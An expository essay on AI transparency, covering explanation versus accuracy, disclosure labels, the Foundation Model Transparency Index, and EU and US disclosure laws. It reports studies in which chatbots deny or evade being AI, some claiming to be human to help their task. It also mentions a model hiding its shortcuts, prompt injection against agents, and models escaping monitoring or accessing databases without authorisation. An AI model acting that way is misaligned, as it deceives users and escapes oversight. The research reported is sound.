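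The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. In practice, explanations probably reduce accuracy least where the jurors most wanted them, because readable models do well on job applications and criminal records but are still weak on brain scans. Alice's loan resembles the recruitment case, since a readable model would probably be almost as accurate and she could act on the reasons before applying again.

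Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) later tested the same trade-off with questionnaires and many more people in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. When people rated how important it was that they could understand an AI system, the average was about 3.7 out of 5 in both the United States and Britain. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. In two of the studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but could not be explained and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, even though they had rated understanding as most important in those situations.

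The preference for accuracy over explanation was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, even though few people would want an AI that is never right, however well it explains itself. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

The finding about high stakes fits the juries' votes on medicine but not their votes on criminal justice. This may be because Nussberger and colleagues told participants how accurate each system was, while the jurors had five days to consider whether anyone could measure the accuracy of predictions about a person's future. People who doubt an accuracy figure have good reason to want an explanation as well.

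People who agree to go without an explanation have to trust that one is really unavailable. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccination scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand.

### The cost of admitting that AI helped

People say they want to know when AI is involved, but they may think less of those who tell them. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who either did or did not disclose that they had used AI. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not prevent it. The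 loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the users disclosed it themselves.

These results give people a reason to stay silent if they are unlikely to get caught. Let *D* be the trust someone loses by disclosing, *E* the larger amount they lose if someone else exposes them, and *p* the chance of exposure. Silence costs *p* × *E* on average, so it is the better choice for their reputation whenever

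*p* < *D* / *E*

If disclosure lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 15, staying silent would preserve more trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two thirds. For an email or a school report, the chance is usually far lower. A legal duty to label AI content can change this calculation by adding a fine to the loss from exposure (*E*), but honest users would still lose trust, since compulsory disclosure also reduced it.

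Labels on content have had mixed effects. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. Readers rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers took the label to mean that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, so a more precise label might do less damage.

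In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled at all. Perhaps readers judge a full argument on its merits, while readers of a headline have little besides the source to judge it by. If so, labels would do least to protect people from persuasive chatbots, which many would want protection from.

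### Does a chatbot admit to being one?

*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, tested whether people who haven't been told if they are talking to an AI can find out by asking. In an initial survey of 503 people in Britain, about 63% said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries scenes such as a bank chat, a dating conversation or a possible scam, and asked what they would say next to find out.

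Participants asked directly whether they were talking to an AI in only 31% of the 3,152 replies. In others, they asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), requested a video call, or tried to trick the software with an odd instruction. Another 37% contained no clear attempt to find out, partly because some participants misunderstood the task. People were less direct in the dating scenes, presumably because the question could insult a real person. So although most people want to know whether they are talking to an AI, many would not ask outright.

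The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a customer service agent. The role instructions did not say whether to admit to being an AI. Text models admitted it in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and OpenAI's models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. Evasive answers also counted as failures, so a low rate does not mean that a model usually claimed to be human.

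In text, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the results, more than the 18% accounted for by the choice of model. A company can also easily stop a model from admitting that it is an AI. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the leading models reduced their rates of admission to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI in nearly 90% of cases without a role to play, 66% with one, and under 5% with this instruction. The AI Security Institute's blog post for general readers, *RealityTest*, includes the 90% and the 5% in its text but leaves out the 66%, which is probably closer to what a bank's customers would encounter.

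A model may conceal that it is an AI even when nobody has told it to. *Is This a Bot?* (Wynne) tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human when this helped them with their task. All eight hid that they were AI when explicitly told to.

### Writing about AI for the public

The AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly with government and AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published a summary for the public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the aims as greater transparency, better public understanding, and a clear account of what AI can do that counters hype and misinformation.

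The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is easiest to follow where it compares AI with people. It reports that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Other results are easier to misread. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable set than those who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded, as many readers will assume. The success rate with AI would be about 34% if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, and about 82% if 50% had.

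Readers also have to take a lot on trust. The Institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret, for good reason, and it chose to describe trends instead of comparing models or companies. Its summary says that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak (get past its safeguards) as the other. It names neither, so a reader cannot use this finding to choose a safer product. The results cover only models released up to October 2025 and are already a poor guide to what AI can do now. The factsheet explains what the government hoped the public would learn, but gives no evidence on whether anyone learned it.

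### Rules that people can learn

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that public familiarity with the rules of AI systems should itself be a goal. A one-off report gives people little chance to develop it. Instead, an organisation that uses AI for important decisions would publish its rules in plain language, always in the same place and with the same terms. The rules would state what the system is for, which factors usually matter and what it must not do. The organisation would announce significant changes in advance, explain them, and show how the old rules correspond to the new ones. Schools and public bodies would teach the basics. An applicant could then learn the rules once and use them again for her next application, much as people learn how a court or a tax office works.

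The paper presents no data of its own. It relies on political theory and on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when an authority explains them clearly and treats people with respect. It also cites a survey experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which putting a policy into proper legal form made people regard it as more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This evidence does not show that plain, stable rules would help people understand AI. The experiment is also slightly awkward support, because legal form increased acceptance even of online censorship, and could presumably do the same for a bad lending model. People's ability to predict and challenge a system's decisions would be a better measure of success than their acceptance of them.

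Published rules also help only if the system follows them. A company could promise that its assistant will always admit to being an AI when asked, which is a simple rule that is easy to learn. But Gausen and colleagues found that even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted it less than half the time for a substantial number of phrasings of the question.

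## What do AI developers disclose?

Developers publish many things about their models, including promises that an assistant will admit to being an AI. This information also matters to people who never deal with the developer. If Alice's bank used a language model to assess her loan application, it would probably buy access to a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) from a company such as OpenAI or IBM. The bank could explain its own lending rules, but it would know only what the developer told it about the model's training and testing.

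Developers publish four main kinds of document.

| Document | What it can tell an outsider | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the model did in the developer's tests, and what safeguards it has | Whether the developer chose good tests |
| Safety framework | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back | Whether the company keeps to this |
| Usage report | What people use the model for | How much harm results |
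| Behaviour rules | How the company wants the model to act | How often the model acts that way |

Developers usually publish a system card with a model, and it can include findings that embarrass them. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, included the figures on the penalty that led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. But developers say more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compared 13 developers and found that 12 had published test results on their model's abilities, while only four had published results on its risks when they released it. This is probably because high ability scores help to sell a model, and evidence of risk could help someone sue. Only two developers gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the ability tests. None adequately disclosed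 how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

Seven of the 13 developers had published thresholds for unacceptable risk, usually in a safety framework. Readers also need a model's system card to see whether it has crossed one. Anthropic has reported the most about usage, with analyses of a million conversations and of the economic tasks that people give its Claude models. But no developer gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Published behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, help outsiders check whether a company intended what its model does, such as refusing a harmless request.

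### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Wan and colleagues' comparison is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its use and how the company deals with misuse.

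The researchers invited 23 companies to answer the questions about their main model. Seven did, and the researchers used public documents to compile reports on six others. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scoring decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could contest them, clarify its answers or disclose more. This process raised scores by almost ten points on average.

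Indicator 21, for example, asks whether the company discloses how much computing it used for the final training run. To earn the point, a company must state the number of arithmetic operations to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated it. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, from the research centre that houses the Index, contains this estimate:

6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour × 832,102 chip-hours ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations

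IBM received the point, which was a little generous because the figure is for Granite 3.0 8B and the researchers were assessing Granite 3.3. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the answer for OpenAI's o3 model as "Not disclosed", so OpenAI received no point.

Companies also get no point for a vague answer. The first indicator covers how a company acquires its training data, and lists possible methods such as crawling the web, licensing data and generating it with other models. IBM named the four methods it used and got the point. OpenAI copied a sentence from its system card about "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers found this unclear. Readers can't tell from it, for example, whether OpenAI trained o3 on text written by other models.

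A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not it has behaved well. IBM earned three points on human-made data by stating that it had not acquired new data of this kind. A company that did pay people to produce data could earn the point for their wages and working conditions by stating that it did not know what they were.

### Which companies disclose most, and about what?

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
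|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| Who compiled the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |

The latest edition on the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025, and the models it covers are now old. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

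Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models. They earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the size, languages, subjects and accessibility of their training data, and eight earned none. They earned 26% on computing and 25% on usage. Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about the energy and water that training used or the carbon it emitted. Companies did better where disclosure helps customers use the product or protects the company legally. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

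The three leaders all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they ask how the developer made it. This would fit Alice's case, since her bank has the bargaining power and staff to demand answers and she doesn't. It isn't the full explanation, because Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored only 39. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

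Developers that release their model's parameters for anyone to download may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs, but their transparency scores averaged only about 30.

### How much did disclosure fall in 2025?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 (41 if rounded) and mentions that the criteria had changed. Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out of the Index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined averaged under 22 in 2025. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49.

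The questions also became harder, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Another difference is that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that writes its own report can include facts that outsiders could not find. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of this gap is probably because secretive companies are less willing to write a report. Still, the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points on average, on a harder test. The average fell so little because IBM and Writer made large gains, while the other five all scored lower.

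Some individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but a year later it did not disclose one. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, when Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. Several leading developers therefore probably disclose less than they did, but a fall of 17 points greatly exaggerates the change.

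### Can a ranking change what companies publish?

When the Index began, its co-leader Rishi Bommasani hoped companies would disclose more if they saw how they compared with competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to this. It kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to write the reports. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points.

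AI21 Labs is the clearest case because the same model was assessed twice on the same questions, about six months apart. The company's score rose from 25 to 75. About half of its 2024 points came from newly disclosed information, and it published its first model card, a short document describing the model. OpenAI, also assessed twice on the same model, gained one point.

Some of the new information was easy to give. For example, several companies stated that they had used no outside workers to produce data. Some companies also said they took part because customers had asked about transparency, so the ranking was not the only pressure on them.

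The effect of a ranking is hard to isolate without a comparison group. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier study of face recognition that had one. It followed up on a study showing that the accuracy of three companies' systems differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that the first study had not covered had gaps about as large as the original ones. A similar comparison gives weaker evidence that the Foundation Model Transparency Index made developers more transparent. In 2024, the eight developers it had already ranked scored only about one point higher than the six it ranked for the first time. Asking companies for a report may therefore have produced more information than ranking them the year before did.

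The effect may not last either. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

### What happens after release

A model's main risks may appear only once millions of people use it. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, examines what 13 organisations have published about the effects of their models. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

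Partnership on AI found that the leading organisations had made "significant" progress over the previous year in sharing information about usage. On reporting incidents and violations of their policies, it rated the leaders' progress "moderate" and the others' "limited". Companies report child sexual abuse material that people generate with their models or upload to them, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They also prioritise collecting feedback on security flaws over feedback on wider safety problems. Partnership on AI is concerned that companies increasingly share information in private, partly because of new laws, and argues that this can't replace public disclosure.

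Developers disclose even less about agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which records what the developers of 30 leading agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no results from tests by others for 23.

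Many developers of AI agents publish safety information only about the underlying model. Leon Staufer, who led the study, objects that important behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory. For example, hidden instructions on a web page can make an agent act against its user, and testing the model alone may not reveal this weakness. Developers had documented it for only two agents. Others may have tested for it without publishing the results.

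Agents that browse the web had the most missing information, with 64% of the safety questions unanswered, compared with 43% for chat agents. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no information on whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. At least six use code and internet addresses designed to make them look like human visitors.

### The case for secrecy

Developers usually withhold information because of competition. Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Index that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argues more specifically that the amount of computation used in training might reveal little by itself, but that combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, it could help competitors work out Google's methods and help attackers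 reverse-engineer the model.

IBM and Writer, however, answered all nine questions on computing, and IBM even gave the estimated cost of its model, $10 million. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company cares about it. This seems hasty, because a company with a $10 million model has fewer secrets worth stealing than one competing to build the world's most capable model. But Google's argument applies much better to a full technical description than to the name of a cloud provider, which OpenAI left out even though it had already made the name public.

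Companies can also disclose more when they need investors. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, did not respond to the Index's invitation in 2025. It and its rival MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took both companies' spending on computing for research and development from their listing documents.

Security is a good reason for withholding some details. Google warns, for instance, that information about its training data could help someone poison it by planting material that makes the model misbehave. Still, eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

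Companies withhold their energy and water use, and security doesn't explain why. Google says this is because the industry has no standard way to measure environmental effects. Partnership on AI agrees that companies report these effects in different ways and that standards are crucial. But a company can get the Index's point with an estimate if it explains its method. A company that can't produce an estimate because its computing provider holds the data also gets the point if it says so.

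Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as a reason developers disclose little about their training data. A detailed list of sources could become evidence against the company that published it. This risk is a poor justification for withholding the list, since authors may need it to find out whether a company has copied their books. The risk also makes companies unlikely to disclose their sources to improve their place in a ranking. Wan and colleagues expect more from a European law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

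### Can the public use any of this?

The Index measures whether information is public, but hardly covers whether the public can understand it. The first two editions covered whether laypeople could follow a company's account of its risks. The definitions of the 2025 indicators leave this out and focus more on details that specialists need, such as the code for repeating a test.

IBM's answer on risk is a good example of what this rewards. It lists scores from a test called ATTAQ, including 0.87 for deception, 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, and adds that high scores are good. A specialist can look up the test, and IBM was the only company to publish enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Most other people wouldn't know whether 0.81 is safe enough, or whether it means the model leaks personal information about a fifth of the time.

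Long disclosures can make information harder to find. To learn which datasets IBM used, a reader has to go through nine pages in the appendix of a technical paper and follow the links in the footnotes. Companies' answers to the Index have also grown longer, partly because the researchers asked for complete answers instead of links to other documents. The longer answers may help readers, who would otherwise have to search through privacy policies, technical papers and system cards themselves.

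For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers spent weeks searching public documents, and separately had an AI agent based on Claude 4 do the same. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on 8 it missed information that they had found. The researchers are experts and had a list of what to look for, so an ordinary reader would surely miss much more. Alice could ask an AI agent to search for her, but this one also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and telling the difference often took deep expertise.

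## What must be disclosed by law, and to whom?

A developer that discloses information voluntarily can leave out whatever it wants. A legal duty removes some of that choice and determines who receives the information. For example, a person affected by a decision may have a right to reasons that nobody else sees, while a regulator may receive test results that the person never sees.

The table lists the main duties in the European Union, California and New York. Where a European fine has two limits, the higher one applies to large companies.

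| Duty | Recipient | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain an automated decision | Affected person | May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the part AI played in a decision | Affected person | August 2026, but see below | Set by each member state |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55: document general-purpose models, report serious incidents | European Commission, business customers | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
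| California's SB 53: report critical incidents, publish a safety framework | State emergency office, public | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: similar duties | State, public | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act, Article 50: disclose chatbots, mark AI content | Users, public | August 2026 (December 2026 for marking by older systems) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
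| California's AI Transparency Act: mark AI content, offer a tool to check it | Public | August 2026, amended in September | $5,000 per violation per day |

### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. People can usually ask for a person to review the decision, give their own view and contest the outcome. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, points out that lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

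The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

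An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had added nothing to its first answer. CK went back to court, and a court-appointed expert recommended giving her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

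The CJEU confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a way that was easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. However complicated the calculation was, CK had to be able to tell which of her data the agency had used. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

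The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is understandable and describes the calculation the agency actually performed. The Court said that if the result that led to CK's refusal differed from the score the agency had sent her, the agency must explain how it arrived at that result. But it is hard for someone in CK's position to establish that an explanation matches the actual calculation. She has a right to check that the data about her are correct, but the Court did not give her a general right to the other people's scores that the expert thought she needed to check the calculation.

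Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company cannot simply refuse access on this ground, but must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see, and it may let the company withhold its formula. The Court also held that an Austrian rule generally denying access that would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

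### What could Alice demand?

Suppose Alice lives in the EU and the bank's software rejected her loan application without a person reviewing it. The bank could tell her that the software used her income and debt, that her debt was too high for her income, and that the software would have approved the loan if she had owed 7,000 instead of 12,000. This explanation would probably satisfy the CJEU if it were true of the bank's model, but giving her the model's parameters would not.

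Attribution shares would be riskier, since a fact that the model used can still receive a share of zero, as her income did. A language model's written reasons would be riskier still, because the bank would have to show that they described what the model had done. Even a counterfactual is incomplete if the bank gives nothing else, since she could learn about the role of her debt without learning that the model also used her income.

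The bank might argue that the GDPR right does not apply because a loan officer made the final decision. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a token human signature is not enough to avoid the rule, but the rule may not apply if the officer really considers the application. If the bank bought a score from a credit agency and relied heavily on it, Alice could demand an explanation from the agency, even if an officer at the bank signed the refusal. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the CJEU held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

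Her right would still be slow to enforce if the bank resisted. CK won her first judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Vienna to decide what the agency had to tell her. Few people would litigate that long over a phone contract. CK's case may help later applicants more than it helped her, because authorities and courts can now apply the ruling without settling the same question again.

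### What did the Digital Omnibus postpone?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

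Article 86 would help Alice most if a loan officer made the final decision, because it is not limited to decisions that software makes alone. The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. Article 86 adds much less if the refusal is fully automated, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

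The start date of this right is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in appointing national authorities. The rules for uses such as credit, hiring and education will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028.

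The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus did not amend that article. *Article 113* of the amended Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Chapter IX among the exceptions. Alice has therefore formally had this right since August 2026.

In practice, Alice may not be able to use Article 86. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they do not apply until December 2027, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. Under the Omnibus, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank that introduces its model in November 2027 avoid Article 86 for as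 long as it does not change the design significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply, but private lenders have no such deadline. Courts may read these provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for Alice's request.

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This interpretation would bring Article 86 close to the CJEU's reading of the GDPR. The GDPR could also change, since Kowalski reports that a second omnibus covering data protection was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

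### What regulators receive

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, which others call foundation models. Under Article 53, developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. This information would help Alice's bank if it used such a model to assess loans. Free and open-source models are largely exempt from both duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

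Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. IBM estimates that training Granite took 5.66 × 10²³, about one eighteenth of that threshold. IBM has the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but would therefore probably have fewer legal duties for Granite than companies with much lower scores have for their models.

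These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, because *Article 113* delayed that power by a year. Since then it has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

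The Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over finished systems, such as chatbots, when one company makes both the system and its underlying model. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. They can first ask for information informally, and the company may decline, but it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. If a company refuses a formal demand, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. These powers would not normally cover the software of Alice's bank, because national financial supervisors remain responsible for AI systems that regulated financial institutions provide.

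California relies more on developers to decide what safety requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53, the state's law on the most capable models. Lawmakers who act too early may adopt rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Companies choose how to manage risks and disclose the evidence for their methods, and the law gives government bodies the means to check what companies tell them.

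As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, defined as companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

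The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could discover that its most powerful model had been stolen and have no duty to report it until somebody was hurt. Losing control of a model also counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They argue that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials should sort the reports.

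### What companies must publish

SB 53 also requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework. In it, each company must explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model's parameters and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these companies must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

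California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. Developers previously faced little more than criticism for breaking a promise in their frameworks, but the state's attorney general can now ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law largely lets companies decide what to promise, however, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. Companies can also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

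New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have adopted frameworks similar to California's SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues say inspired them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Because several states require similar documents, a developer can probably reuse much of the same material.

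The AI Act requires developers to publish less of this material. They must publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, but the documentation on testing goes to the AI Office and to business customers. The European disclosures may therefore be more useful to an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books, and California's to a researcher who wants to know when a company would stop a release, but neither would include anything about Alice's loan.

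### Notices and hidden marks

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and other systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Kowalski explains that the notice must come no later than the first interaction but can take any clear form. A bank can comply with a line at the top of the chat window. This is more reliable than waiting for customers to ask whether they are talking to AI, since chatbots often don't give a clear answer. The duty does not apply when a human employee uses AI to help draft replies.

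Article 50 requires the maker of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text the system generates. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Organisations must tell people when they use AI to make a deepfake, or when they publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. A listed company's report for investors may need a label if AI altered it, but a fantasy novel written by AI does not need one.

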